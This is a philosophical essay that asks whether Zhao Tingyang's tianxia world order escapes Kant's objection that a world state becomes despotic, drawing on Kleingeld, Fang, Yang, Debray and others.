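# Does tianxia escape Kant's objection that a world state becomes despotic?

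## What is tianxia, and what kind of world government did Kant reject?

Tianxia (天下, literally "under heaven") is an old Chinese word for the world, and people in China still use it in that everyday sense. Since the early 2000s, Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has also used it as the name for a political theory. He proposes a world order in which an institution belonging to all peoples stands above states, and he argues that this order could bring lasting peace without an empire.

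The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) set out Europe's best-known plan for lasting peace in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short book in the form of a treaty, with articles and supplements. In it he warned that a single power over the whole earth would turn into a despotism, and opponents of world government still repeat that warning. Zhao wants an authority over the whole earth, so the warning seems to apply to him. But Kant had in mind something narrower than "world government", and whether the warning applies to Zhao depends on what that was.

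### Universal monarchy, world republic and league

Kant observes that no court has authority over states, so each judges its own case and fights for its own rights. Victory depends on strength, so it cannot settle who was right, and a peace treaty ends a war without removing the conditions that lead to another. Kant concludes from reason that war is an illegitimate way to settle rights and that peace is an immediate duty. He then considers three arrangements that might end the fighting and judges them very differently.

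If one state absorbed all the others, the result would be what Kant calls a universal monarchy. Ian Johnston's 2012 translation of Kant's *On Perpetual Peace* describes it as a fusing together of nations by a power that has come to dominate the rest. It doesn't need a monarch, since the term applies whenever formerly separate states disappear into one overgrown power. Kant thinks that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure peace in this way, by ruling the entire world if possible. Yet he considers this outcome worse than the existing condition of separate states, armed and always close to war. He argues that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows, until a "soulless despotism" sinks into anarchy.

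States could instead do what individuals do when they leave a lawless condition and found a state. They could give up their freedom to act as they please, accept public laws that someone can enforce against them, and form a state whose members are themselves states. This is the world republic, or state of states, and Kant expects it to grow until it includes all the peoples of the earth. Kant classifies governments more by how they use power than by how many people hold it. In a republic, as he uses the word, the body that makes the laws is separate from the one that carries them out, and the citizens have representatives. In a despotism, the state carries out laws of its own making, and the ruler treats the public will as his private will. A world republic would therefore have real power over its members, under laws they share.

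A voluntary league of states requires much less of its members. They promise to keep the peace and to protect one another's freedom, but they submit to no common law and nobody can coerce them. Kant hoped the league would form around one powerful and enlightened people that had made itself a republic, with other states joining one after another. Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he pictured it as a congress to which states bring their disputes for arbitration.

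Kant calls the world republic the idea of reason and considers it right in theory, but in practice he recommends the league. He writes that states do not want a world republic, so the league must serve as its "negative surrogate", a second-best that holds back war without ending the danger of a new outbreak.

Many readers have found this step embarrassing, because Kant insists elsewhere that nobody may adjust what is right to suit what people happen to want, and here he seems to do exactly that. *Kant's Theory of Peace* (Kleingeld 2006) describes three interpretations. On the standard view, the league is Kant's final goal. A small minority holds that he really wanted a federation with the power to coerce its members. Kleingeld argues that he wanted the league as the only permissible way to reach a world republic.

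Kleingeld's argument rests on a difference between persons and states. Individuals in a lawless condition may be compelled to enter a legal order because they have none to lose, but the citizens of a state already have one. Forcing them into a world state, on somebody else's conception of right, would override them as makers of their own laws, even if they live under a despot and would be glad to lose him. Kleingeld compares it to a policy of freeing an abused spouse from a marriage and then assigning the victim a new and better partner. She adds that Kant favoured a federation with coercive powers in 1784 and turned to the league in the 1790s, possibly after watching revolutionary France "liberate" neighbours who resisted.

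Kleingeld's reading fits the text better than its rivals. Kant complains that states reject in practice what is right in theory, and the complaint would be pointless if he wanted only a league. But a remark in the same article of the treaty fits this reading less well. Kant observes that many peoples within one state would make up only one people, which contradicts the assumption that there are separate peoples whose relations need regulating. A defender of the world republic therefore has to show that its member states would remain states.

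Kant rejected outright a universal monarchy, in which peace comes from one state absorbing the others. He had no general objection to states giving up part of their sovereignty, and he thought that reason requires them to do so. His objection therefore doesn't apply to Zhao's proposal merely because it places an institution above states. Good intentions would not be enough to meet the objection, however, since on Kleingeld's account even a just world republic may not force states to join.

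### The three senses of tianxia

In *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, Zhao (2009) gives "tianxia" three meanings: the earth, or all the land under the sky; a common choice by all peoples, an agreement in their "hearts"; and a political system for the world, with a global institution that keeps order.

In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, an essay for a general audience, Zhao explains that the agreement involves the heart more than the mind because the heart has feelings. He also says that the world achieves tianxia only when the physical, psychological and political realms coincide. Zhao argues that a conqueror who held all the land on earth would still not possess the world, because he would not have the hearts of its people. By the same standard, Zhao calls the present globe a "non-world", because it has land and people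 but no institution that represents all of them.

The agreement of hearts is important to the theory because, by definition, it separates tianxia from conquest. The Chinese term is *minxin*, "people's hearts", and Zhao admits that it is hard to define. Philosophers at the Free University of Berlin pressed him on it in November 2019, in a discussion published in Chinese as Zhao, Feger and colleagues' *柏林论辩* ("Berlin Debates"). He described *minxin* as general acceptance of things that are good for people generally, conceded that this was still vague, and added that it can differ from what people want. A ruler could therefore claim *minxin* for a policy that people do not want.

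### The Zhou system and the new tianxia

Zhao takes his model from the Zhou dynasty, which he dates from about 1046 to 256 BC. By his account, the Zhou were a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people who overthrew the Shang, a people of more than a million, and then led about a thousand tribes that they could not control by force. They therefore set up a system in which a royal centre was surrounded by many sub-states that largely ran their own affairs. The system ended in 221 BC, when the ruler of Qin annexed the other states and founded a centralized empire.

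Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher from Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Berlin meeting that the sources for the early Zhou are too thin to reconstruct such an age, that it lasted only 275 years, and that countless wars among the sub-states followed. Zhao countered that the political model lasted about 800 years, even if effective Zhou rule did not. But he also said that the true history of the Zhou matters little to him, because he took only the concept of tianxia from them and invented the theory himself. This works well enough as a defence against historians, but it means he cannot then cite centuries of Zhou peace as proof that his own scheme would work.

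The new tianxia that Zhao proposes for the future differs from the Zhou system, but his writings do not always keep the two apart. His 2009 article mentions Chinese papers from 2003, and the first book, *The Tianxia System*, came out in Chinese in 2005. An article in English followed in 2006. The 2009 article describes the Zhou design at length and offers it as a starting point for thinking about a world institution. A second Chinese book appeared in 2016 and was published in English as *All under Heaven* in 2021. In an interview with a Russian journal, *Система «Тянься» для будущего мира и мира в будущем* ("Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future"), Zhao (2024) calls the 2005 book only an introduction and the 2016 book the complete theory, so his later statements should count for more where they conflict with earlier ones.

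The new tianxia has no Son of Heaven, as the Zhou called their king. Zhao says he has removed the hierarchy and one-man command of the ancient idea, leaving a network without a single centre. In Berlin he described a peaceful world system guaranteed by a world constitution. Existing states would survive. The historian Peter Zarrow (2025), reviewing *All under Heaven*, explains that national sovereignty would continue alongside a "world sovereignty" that limits it and covers questions affecting all humanity. The peoples of the world would not have to share a faith. Zhao refuses to call tianxia a community because he thinks a community, unlike a system, needs common beliefs.

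Zhao does not expect any of this soon. The conditions he lists include further progress in artificial intelligence, new energy sources such as controlled fusion, a common currency, a single world tax rate and large changes in the political systems of individual states. He also denies that the theory has anything to do with diplomacy, including China's. Zarrow accepts that Zhao is not providing cover for Chinese expansion, but complains that he says virtually nothing about how to reach the new order and little about what it would look like. The complaint is fair, and it affects any test of the theory against Kant, because on many points Zhao offers a principle but does not describe an institution.

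Zhao bases the new tianxia on three principles, which he calls constitutional concepts. He has repeated them with little change since the 2016 book, including in *Tianxia*, which pairs his essay with a reply by the French philosopher Régis Debray, and in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024), a conversation with the sociologist Sari Hanafi. They also appear in the abstract of a Chinese journal article, *天下理论的先验逻辑* (2024) ("The Transcendental Logic of Tianxia Theory"), which adds a moral and an epistemic tianxia to the political one.

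- Internalization of the world means that one shared system takes in all nations, so that nobody remains outside it (*wuwai*, "no outside") and no country can push the costs of its actions onto outsiders.
- Relational rationality means that reducing mutual hostility comes before maximizing one's own exclusive interest.
- Confucian Improvement means that a change counts as an improvement only if every party gains from it at once, a stricter test than the economist's usual one, which asks only that somebody gains and nobody loses.

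### Why Zhao left Kant

Zhao told the Berlin meeting that he had long trusted Kant's theory of peace but found that it works only among states with similar values, religions and political systems. In his view, it therefore cannot resolve what the American political scientist Samuel Huntington called the clash of civilizations. He had also come to see international politics, with its deterrence, sanctions, interventions and balances of power, as a game that has never resolved a deep conflict.

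The charge about similarity is only partly fair. Kant requires every state to have a republican constitution, but not a common religion. In the passage on universal monarchy, he relies on differences of language and religion to keep nations from merging, while growing culture gradually brings them closer to agreement on principles. Zhao's second reason is more fundamental. If the problem lies in relations between states, a league cannot solve it, because a league consists only of such relations. The solution must then be sought at the level of the world as a whole, where Kant placed both what he hoped for and what he feared.

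Debray doubts that there can be unity without some dominating force to create it. He asks in which language anyone would draft a global constitution, who would appoint its supreme court and where the capital would be. Zhao replies that tianxia has no place for a king, because "the system itself is king". This does not adequately answer Kant, since a universal monarchy does not need a king. Zhao's other safeguards are the layers of self-governing units, the absence of any outside, the ethic of reducing hostility, and procedures for judging whoever holds power at the top. The remaining question is whether these safeguards answer Kant's warning or only rename what he warned of.

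## Why did Kant think a world state would become despotic?

Kant warned of despotism in two short passages, written two years apart. He did not fully explain his reasons in either, so readers disagree about what he feared. Some think he objected to conquest or colonial rule, others to the loss of cultural differences or the size of a world state. Zhao would need a different answer to each objection, so the wording of the passages matters.

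### The warnings of 1793 and 1795

The earlier passage comes from Kant's *On the Common Saying*, a 1793 essay against the view that a principle can be right in theory but useless in practice. In its last part, Kant replies to Moses Mendelssohn, a philosopher who held that individuals make moral progress while humanity only swings back and forth between fixed limits. Kant thinks humanity can improve, and he expects much of the pressure to improve to come from the cost of war. He argues that armies grow, prices rise, and no peace lasts long enough for states to save for the next war.

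Kant argues that violence among individuals eventually drives them to accept public law and form a state. In the same way, constant war must in the end drive states, even against their will, into a "cosmopolitan constitution", a single legal order for the world. But he allows that this universal peace might endanger freedom even more, "from another quarter", by leading to "the most fearful despotism" (8:310, volume and page in the standard German edition). In that case, the distress of war must instead push states into a looser federation with no single head, under a law of nations they have agreed on.

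Kant writes "if" here, so he is not saying that every worldwide legal order must turn despotic. The threat from "another quarter" is people's own government, which would take away their freedom in a united world as hostile neighbours do in a world of separate states. His only evidence is a remark in parentheses that this has happened more than once with states that had grown too large, and he names none of them.

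In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:367), Kant's claim that a world state would become despotic is no longer conditional. He begins from the law between states, which presupposes several independent states. Even without a federation to keep the peace, he prefers that situation to a universal monarchy because, he argues, laws lose more and more of their force as a government extends its borders. The result is a "soulless despotism" that first destroys "the seeds of good" and then declines into anarchy.

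The order of events looks odd, since weak laws suggest too little government and despotism suggests too much, and Kant does not explain the connection. A plausible explanation is that when a ruler's general laws no longer bind distant provinces, he still has soldiers and officials there, and can rule for a long time through the orders they give. But he has also done away with the habits and institutions that might have taken over from him, so when people stop obeying those orders, nothing else holds them together.

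Kant then contrasts the peace of despotism, which comes from weakening everybody's energies "in the graveyard of freedom", with the peace he wants, which comes from the liveliest competition among those energies. Earlier in the book, he warns that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only over the graveyard of humanity. Ending war was not enough for Kant, because extermination and despotism would both do that. Zhao therefore cannot answer Kant's objection to a world state merely by showing that tianxia would end war.

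### What Kant meant by despotism

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:352), Kant defines despotism as the state carrying out laws that it made itself. He concludes that a democracy in the strict sense, in which the whole people both makes the laws and applies them, is necessarily a despotism. In such a democracy, "all" decide about one person who disagrees, even though they are not all without that person.

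Kant explains why lawmaking and government should be separate by comparing them to two steps in a syllogism. Lawmaking is like the major premise, which states a general rule, and government is like the minor premise, which brings a particular case under that rule. If the same person does both, he can change the rule whenever a case doesn't suit him.

A defender of a world authority cannot answer Kant by describing the wise people who would run it. Kant notes that Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well but left it to Domitian and Commodus, even though people had known from early on that both were unfit to rule. He argues that this could not have happened under a good constitution.

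Kant gives a different definition in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), at 7:330. There he sorts political conditions by whether they contain law, freedom and force:

| Condition | Law | Freedom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | yes | yes | no |
| Despotism | yes | no | yes |
| Barbarism | no | no | yes |
| Republic | yes | yes | yes |

By this definition, a despotism has laws and enforces them but leaves people no freedom. A government could keep its legislature and executive strictly separate and still be despotic.

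Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, reconciles the definitions by distinguishing two levels of despotism. A state may lack a public will, meaning it has no published laws that anyone can rely on, because whoever applies the laws can change them at any moment. Or it may have public and stable laws but lack a general will, because those laws serve somebody's private interest and are not laws everyone could rationally agree to.

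Fang, a philosopher at Peking University, uses the distinction to resolve an apparent contradiction. In 1795 Kant thought that a monarchy could reform itself into a republic more easily than a democracy could. Two years later he called autocracy, rule by one person, the form of state most conducive to despotism. According to Fang, Kant was thinking in 1795 of states that had not yet separated their powers. A king in such a state needs ministers and must give them rules to follow, which is a first step toward separation. By 1797, in Fang's reading, Kant was taking the separation for granted and asking whose interests the laws would serve. The risk of despotism then grows as the number of lawmakers shrinks.

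The distinction is useful, but Fang is wrong about when Kant drew it. He holds that Kant had not yet distinguished despotism from barbarism when he wrote his warnings. But the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* entry traces the definition of despotism as law and force without freedom to lectures of 1777–8, and that definition already separates it from barbarism. So in 1795 Kant may have had this narrower sense in mind and pictured a world state with working laws but no free people. This is uncertain, because in the same book he defines despotism by the lack of a separation of powers. A world authority should have to have laws that are public and stable, and whose content everyone under them could accept.

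### Conquest, colonies, cultures and size

Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant did not think a world federation was more likely to become despotic than its member states. In her view, Kant's 1795 warning about despotism applies only to a universal monarchy, not to a federation whose members remain states.

She has considerable evidence. Kant continued to describe a legal order for the whole world as the goal. He hoped that peaceful contact between distant peoples would bring humanity closer to a cosmopolitan constitution, and in 1797 he called all rights between states provisional until states unite as individuals do when they become a people. He never criticized the Americans for joining their states under one government, as he should have if he objected to every transfer of sovereignty. In his book on religion, he called a fusion of states harmful if it came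 prematurely, before people had become morally better, which suggests that a later union might do no harm.

Kleingeld also addresses Kant's remark that many peoples in one state would make up only one people, which seemed to count against the world republic. She argues that Kant saw no contradiction in a state made of states. His subject in that article was law between states, which has nothing to apply to once only one state exists.

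On Kleingeld's account, Kant's worry was compulsion. She finds a modern example in a 1988 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Carson, who suggested that the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, could agree on a world state, unite, and then compel other nations to join. On her reading, Kant forbids this, however just the resulting state might be.

The end of the 1793 essay supports her. Shortly after his warning, Kant writes that the only possible remedy for the insecurity of states is public law, backed by a power to which every state must submit. He compares the European balance of power to a house in Swift that was so perfectly balanced that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on it. He expects statesmen to ridicule the idea of a universal state of nations, but he trusts the theory and urges rulers to act so that such a state can come about. Kant would hardly have ended the essay this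 way if he believed that every world state ends in despotism.

The same essay gives Kleingeld less support on the role of the league. She takes the league to be a stage on the way to a world republic, but in the 1793 sentence the looser federation is a fallback in case the stronger union proves too dangerous. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* finds it surprising that Kant demanded enforceable law among states in 1793 and by 1797 was content with a revocable alliance without sovereign power. Kant seems to have changed his mind about how far to press for enforceable law, and no reading makes all the texts agree.

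A bigger gap in Kleingeld's account is that she does not explain the reason Kant gives at 8:367, which is that laws lose their force as a government's borders move outward. He does not attribute the despotism to conquest, and laws would weaken just as much in a huge state that everybody had joined freely. Fang argues that a violent origin cannot by itself make a state despotic, since Kant conceded that most states began in violence and still expected them to reform, so despotism depends on how the state governs now. Fang adds that the 1793 sentence is about what a universal peace leads to once it exists, not how it came about.

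Kleingeld has identified a real objection in Kant, but Kant makes it elsewhere in the book, where he says that states have "outgrown" compulsion by others. That objection adds to his warning about size but cannot replace it.

Fang reports Arthur Ripstein's reading that the remark about soulless despotism expresses Kant's rejection of colonialism. Kant did reject colonialism. He complains that Europeans treated America, the Spice Islands and the Cape as land without owners, because the inhabitants counted as nothing to them, and that they brought troops into India under the pretext of setting up trading posts. He thought China and Japan wise to restrict such visitors. But he makes these points in his article on hospitality, the right of a stranger not to meet with hostility on arrival, and there he condemns the injustice done to the inhabitants. When he warns of despotism, he is discussing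 neighbouring states and the reach of law. Colonial empires may be good examples of overextended government, but Kant does not use them as such.

Fang reports that B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka consider a single world state despotic because it tends to eliminate cultural diversity and fails to allow for differences among its peoples. Fang answers that they confuse two senses of "people". Kant usually uses the word for a group of individuals under common laws, and he has a separate word, *Stammvolk*, for a people with a supposed common ancestry, as Kleingeld points out. A state in his sense can contain many cultures.

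That is correct, but Byrd and Hruschka are partly right. Kant relies on differences of language and religion to prevent a premature merger, even though he admits that they breed hatred and provide pretexts for war. Losing those differences would not by itself make a world state despotic, but it would remove one obstacle to a despot.

The remaining explanation is size, which Kant mentions in both passages. In 1797, as Kleingeld notes, he argued that a state of states covering the whole earth would be too large to govern and could not protect its members, while several such bodies would go to war with one another again. He concluded that perpetual peace is unachievable, but that everyone has a duty to keep approaching it.

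Ingeborg Maus thinks these remarks reflect Kant's concern with how much territory a democracy can cover. Fang finds this the most plausible of the rival explanations but rejects it, because Kant believed that a democracy can be despotic and a monarchy republican. Maus is right that size is the cause, but something other than democracy must connect size to despotism.

### Fang's explanation, and how much of it is Kant's

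Kant thought that power corrupts the judgment of anyone who holds it. In 1784 he called the resulting problem the hardest of all: human beings need a master to stop them from abusing their freedom, but the master will be another human being who needs one too. Yet he expected individual states, even monarchies, to improve through gradual reform. Fang begins by asking why the same hope would not extend to a world state.

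Fang argues that reform depends on a public sphere, the open discussion in which citizens judge laws and press rulers to change them. People join it partly out of love of honour and partly because they see that their own interests are at stake. In a world state, he argues, both motives would fade, because most people would live far from anyone with power and the laws made at the top would be so general that few could tell how they were affected. A few intellectuals might keep arguing, but Fang thinks that a ruler gives way only to general opposition. He thinks local self-government would not make up for this, because in Kant's account local authorities receive all their power from the supreme one. Fang adds that the ruler of a world state would have no foreign rival to worry about. He concludes that even a world state that its members had founded voluntarily, on republican lines, would be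 in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary state.

Much of this argument is Fang's own. Kant does not mention public discussion in either passage, and Fang says only that public spirit "may be" what Kant meant by "the seeds of good". That reading fits the passage, which ends by praising lively competition. The empirical support is weaker. Fang cites Joshua McDonnell's 2020 systematic review, which found that people participate less in politics as municipalities grow. But a world state would be far larger than any municipality, and a fall in participation is not yet despotism. Large countries can also have a more vigorous press than small ones.

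Fang also reads the term "universal monarchy" too broadly. He relies on Franz Bosbach, a historian of the concept, who found that in eighteenth-century usage it meant a supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of all states. Fang infers that Kant's warning covers any world state. But Kant describes a blending of states, and he reserves "world republic" for something he approves of in theory. Fang replies that Kant rejected the world state in practice. But the 1793 essay argues throughout against separating theory from practice in that way, and Kant concludes that, on the cosmopolitan level too, what reason establishes in theory holds in practice.

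The most defensible reading draws on both Kleingeld and Fang. Kant kept the world republic as a goal, but he also believed that size endangers freedom however the members came to join. If so, an authority that all states had entered freely would meet Kant's objection as Kleingeld reads it, but not as Fang reads it. Zhao defines tianxia by the agreement of people's hearts. If that agreement were real, it would answer the objection about conquest but not the one about size.

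### Did Kant know too little history?

Some critics think Kant's warning is out of date. Fang reports that Jürgen Habermas and Thomas Pogge trace his arguments about size, language and religion to his limited historical experience. This is an obvious suspicion, because governments in the 1790s needed weeks or longer to send an order across an ocean, and Kant's only stated evidence is a parenthetical remark about unnamed states that had grown too large.

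Fang agrees that technology can largely solve the problem of governing at a distance, but he doesn't think it will necessarily solve the problem of participation, because people who can follow world politics may still not care to. He also expects governments to gain more from new tools than citizens do, since governments have stronger motives and more resources to use them for social control.

The reply is a good one, but it gives up the only reason Kant states in 1795, that law weakens as territory grows, and defends his warning with a reason that Fang supplied. It also departs from Kant's prediction that the soulless despotism would sooner or later fall apart, since a government that could enforce its will everywhere would be less likely to do so. The technology that answers Kant's doubt about whether a world state could hold together might therefore make a despotic one last longer.

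Philosophers have continued to use Kant's warning without always asking which version they need. John Rawls appealed to it in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he ruled out world government and recommended a confederation of independent peoples. Kleingeld objects that Rawls borrowed reasons Kant had directed only against a dominant state, and so avoided discussing whether a world federation would be desirable. She adds that peoples who respect the law can still disagree about important matters and may need an enforceable ruling. In 1995, Habermas argued for a United Nations with stronger coercive powers. By 2006, in *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance*, he was trying to separate the idea of a worldwide legal condition from that of a world republic.

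### Six charges

The passages and the disputes about them contain at least six separate objections. Some of these could apply to a world authority even if others don't.

1. Law weakens with size. Kant states this one outright in 1795. As a government covers more territory its laws bind less, and on the most plausible reading its rulers fall back on orders.
2. No rival disciplines the ruler. Kant held that the danger of war moderates despotism, because a state needs wealth to be strong and its people need some freedom to produce wealth.
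3. Citizens are too distant to criticize. This is Fang's reconstruction, and it rests on Kant's view that rulers reform when an alert public can see and oppose what they do.
4. Members join under force. Kleingeld takes this to be the heart of Kant's objection. It concerns how an authority comes into being, so an order could fail here and still govern tolerably afterwards.
5. Rulers treat subjects as children. In the 1793 essay Kant calls a government that decides for its subjects how they should be happy the greatest despotism thinkable, and Fang equates the despotism of a world state with it.
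6. Differences between peoples disappear. Kant relied on languages and religions to keep states from merging too soon, and on competition to keep peace from becoming mere exhaustion.

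## Is tianxia a world state at all?

Zhao could avoid Kant's objection most quickly by denying that tianxia is a state. Kant warned about a single government over the whole world, so his warning would not apply to an order without one. In the Berlin discussion Zhao published with colleagues, he said he does not want to found a world state and would instead add a new layer on top of the existing world. That layer would deal with problems that affect the whole world, and each state would keep the power to decide its domestic affairs.

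In his 2020 exchange with Debray in the magazine *Noema*, Zhao followed his remark that "the system itself is king" with a comparison to Switzerland. Its cantons and language groups live together as roughly equal parts, he writes, and Bern is mainly a point of coordination. The presidency rotates and carries so little power that some citizens cannot name the president.

Switzerland is an odd example for his purpose, because it is a state. It has a federal constitution, an army and federal taxes, and its cantons cannot leave at will. It also became a federal state partly by force. In 1847 a majority of the cantons went to war against seven that had formed a separate alliance, defeated them within a month, and adopted the federal constitution the following year. The comparison shows that a strong union can manage without a strong ruler, but not that tianxia could manage without being a state.

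Zhao's claim that existing states would survive is more convincing. Zarrow compares him with Kang Youwei, a Chinese reformer who around 1900 imagined a united world in which nations no longer existed. Zhao keeps them, so tianxia is not the fusion of states that Kant called universal monarchy. But many empires have also let their subjects run their own affairs. The Shanghai historian Xu Jilin points out in *The New Tianxia* (2018) that successful empires such as the Roman, Persian and British did not demand uniformity. Border regions could keep their religions, cultures and a good deal of self-government as long as they stayed loyal to the centre.

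Zhao's definition of tianxia includes a global institution that keeps order, so whether tianxia is a world state depends on what that institution may do. Matsudaira, in *Tianxia, or another Grossraum?*, takes the word in the Chinese classics to mean an ideal relationship between states. If Zhao meant only that, he would be proposing a standard of conduct, and Kant's warning would not apply.

### The powers Zhao listed in 2009

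Zhao's most detailed list of the centre's powers is in his 2009 article, where he calls the centre a "world government". The list describes the Zhou system. The centre is responsible for universal laws, arbitrates between sub-states and controls shared resources such as rivers, lakes and minerals. It examines whether each sub-state is politically legitimate and decides whether to recognize it. It supervises social and political conditions inside the sub-states, and it leads punitive expeditions against any that break universal law or order.

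The sub-states run their own economies and keep their own customs and values. In return, they owe contributions in proportion to their production and natural resources, and must help with disasters and water control. Zhao describes them as independent in almost every form of life "except their political legitimacy and obligations". This exception is large, because a government that needs recognition from above has good reason to change any domestic policy the centre dislikes, even one it formally controls.

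Zhao never says which of these powers, if any, the new tianxia would keep. He writes that the Zhou concept is too old for the present world but that certain points in it could be helpful. In Berlin he spoke of a world constitution with matching institutions, but he described none of the institutions except a voting scheme.

His other commitments suggest that he would need most of the old powers. He faults the United Nations because it does not stand above states and has no substantial power to govern, so it cannot resist a superpower. He told the Berlin meeting that the European Union is too weakly held together and somewhat resembles the loose alliance of small states before the Zhou. Tianxia would therefore have to bind its members more tightly than the EU does, and the EU already has a court whose rulings bind governments.

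The upper layer would also have many responsibilities. Zhao's list of world-scale problems includes nuclear weapons, climate, energy, artificial intelligence, genetics, the internet, global finance, and human rights and duties. States now handle much of this at home. A promise to leave domestic affairs to them means little until someone decides which affairs are domestic, and if the world authority decides, it can expand its own powers.

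Zhao goes further in the 2009 article, arguing that an institution is good only if it works at every political level. Families, states and the world should be consistent in how they govern, as "different manifestations of one universal institution", and good government should pass from the higher levels to the lower. In his 2024 interview, Zhao still expected that tianxia would require individual states to change their political systems significantly. Somebody would have to judge whether a state had changed enough, and the power to recognize or reject sub-states was a power to make that kind of judgement.

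Luise Müller, a legal scholar at the Technical University of Dresden, asked Zhao in Berlin whether his scheme needs a central power to punish those who refuse to cooperate. Zhao answered that stable rules come from either mature custom or a strong authority, and that altruism is too rare and fragile to replace them. He added that he had no practical strategy to offer. A new world constitution would have no long custom behind it, so by his account it would need a strong authority.

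### A test by powers instead of names

The Zhou centre was a universal monarchy in the eighteenth-century sense that Bosbach describes, because its rights to supervise every sub-state and to punish offenders gave it a right to intervene in the affairs of all of them. The new tianxia would also be a universal monarchy if it kept either right.

Bartelson (2018) explains that those writers were coming to define a state by its supreme and indivisible authority, which made states and empires hard to tell apart. Calling tianxia something other than a state would therefore not have impressed them. For most of them, the important contrast was between an empire and a composite body, such as a union or a compound republic. Kant draws a similar contrast between universal monarchy and the world republic. The new tianxia, whose members remain states, looks much more like the world republic.

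| Power | Kant's world republic | Zhou system | New tianxia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make law that binds states | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a world constitution |
| Settle disputes between states | Yes | Yes | Probably, but Zhao describes no court |
| Use force against a state that breaks the law | Yes | Yes, by punitive expedition | Open |
| Recognize or reject a state's government | Unstated, though Kant wants every state to be a republic | Yes | Open |
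| Supervise conditions inside states | Unstated | Yes | Open, though states keep domestic affairs |
| Control shared resources | Unstated | Yes | Probably, at least for energy and climate |
| Collect contributions | Unstated | Yes | Probably, since Zhao expects a single world tax rate |

If the new tianxia kept all the Zhou powers, it would have the force of a world republic and an explicit right to judge how its members govern themselves. Kant was wary of such interference, and *Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids any state to interfere by force in the constitution and government of another. That rule covers relations between separate states, so it does not strictly bind a common authority, but it shows how much weight he gave to a people's control over its own institutions. If the new tianxia dropped the three powers that Zhao leaves open, nobody could enforce its constitution against a state,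 and it would be close to Kant's league.

Kant also argued that states cannot wage punitive war on one another, because punishment requires a superior and a subordinate. So an institution that is allowed to send punitive expeditions is a superior over states, whatever its founder calls it. Puranen (2019) describes tianxia theorists as wanting "some kind of world government", and that description seems to fit Zhao.

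### Who decides?

In *Schmitt的思想是否可構成對普世帝國的批判？* ("Can Schmitt's Thought Serve as a Critique of Universal Empire?", 2017), Yang Shang-ju argues that tianxia is a universal empire described in Chinese terms. Yang, then at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, takes his argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who attacked the League of Nations between the world wars and joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

Schmitt asked who decides whether an armed action is aggression or a legitimate measure to keep the peace. The League left its members sovereign, so in practice its strongest members decided, and they could call their own operations something other than war. Yang mentions that France occupied the Ruhr in 1923 because Germany had not paid reparations, but the occupation did not count as a war of aggression.

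Yang argues that a world government faces the same question more acutely. An authority that guarantees peace must be able to decide who has broken it, and a body that makes the final decision is sovereign over everyone else. Zhao denies that tianxia is a state but describes it as the highest political unit. Yang replies that "sovereignty" means the highest power, and asks what such a body could be if not a world state. He finds no essential difference between Zhao's design and that of Dante, who argued in *De Monarchia* that separate rulers will always quarrel unless a single ruler stands above them.

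One can ask this question without sharing Schmitt's politics. Robin Celikates, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, asked Zhao who would finally define harmony and the common good, and whether defining them is not already a political act. Zhao replied that values should rest on ontological reasons, meaning reasons drawn from the conditions that let people exist together. He agreed that otherwise the definition would itself become politics. But philosophical reasons do not settle a specific dispute, such as one over a river. Somebody has to rule on it, and the losing side may reject the ruling.

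Yang draws on Zhao's 2005 book and some shorter pieces, and Zhao's later writings partly answer him. Zhao now favours a voting scheme called smart democracy, in which expert committees can veto the public's choices. He thus specifies who would decide, but he also concedes Yang's point that somebody must decide.

Yang shows that tianxia would be a world government, but not that it would be despotic. He groups Kant's world republic with universal empire and sets aside what form the world government takes, but for Kant the form of government distinguishes a republic from a despotism. Final authority can also rest with a procedure that no single body controls. In many federations, for example, a court rules on the law, a legislature can change the law, and the voters or the member states can change the constitution.

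Debray's questions about language, judges and a capital concern the practical side of the same problem. In letters he and Zhao published in 2014, which Yang quotes, he also asked who would elect the world government and to whom it would answer. Zhao replied that the concrete institutions of power are hard to imagine in advance.

People could choose a capital or a working language later without changing the nature of the order, but the question of who appoints and dismisses the judges can't be left open in the same way. The answer determines whether the body that applies the law is independent of the body that makes it, and Kant defined despotism by the absence of that separation.

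Debray adds that every federation needs a "federator", a central power that creates it, and he suspects that for tianxia this would be China. He overstates the case, since the American states formed a union without one of them conquering the rest. He also assumes that nation-states will have disappeared, although Zhao keeps them. But Zhao has not said who would take the first steps, and a powerful state that took them would have a large say in the constitution.

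### Joining, refusing and punishment

Kleingeld reads Kant as objecting above all to compulsion. On that reading, a world authority could have all the powers of a state and still meet the objection if its members had joined freely. In his 2009 account, Zhao comes close to promising that they would. Any nation may take part, or associate with the order, if it is at peace with the nations already inside. Zhao reserves punitive expeditions for sub-states that break universal law, and he does not authorize force against a nation that merely stays out. Yang reports that in the 2005 book Zhao pictured foreign peoples entering voluntarily, in a process closer to conversion than to conquest.

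But Zhao also argues that a political system can claim perpetual peace only when nothing remains outside it. A peaceful country that preferred not to join would therefore leave the order incomplete. Zhao's list sets a condition for joining but includes no rule for refusing or leaving. Without such a rule, the promise to exclude nobody can turn into a requirement that every country join.

*Re-Worlding China*, published by E-International Relations, identifies a related problem in the belief that tianxia produces harmony spontaneously. The belief implies that tianxia has already shaped what its members are, so they are obliged to accept harmony before they have chosen it.

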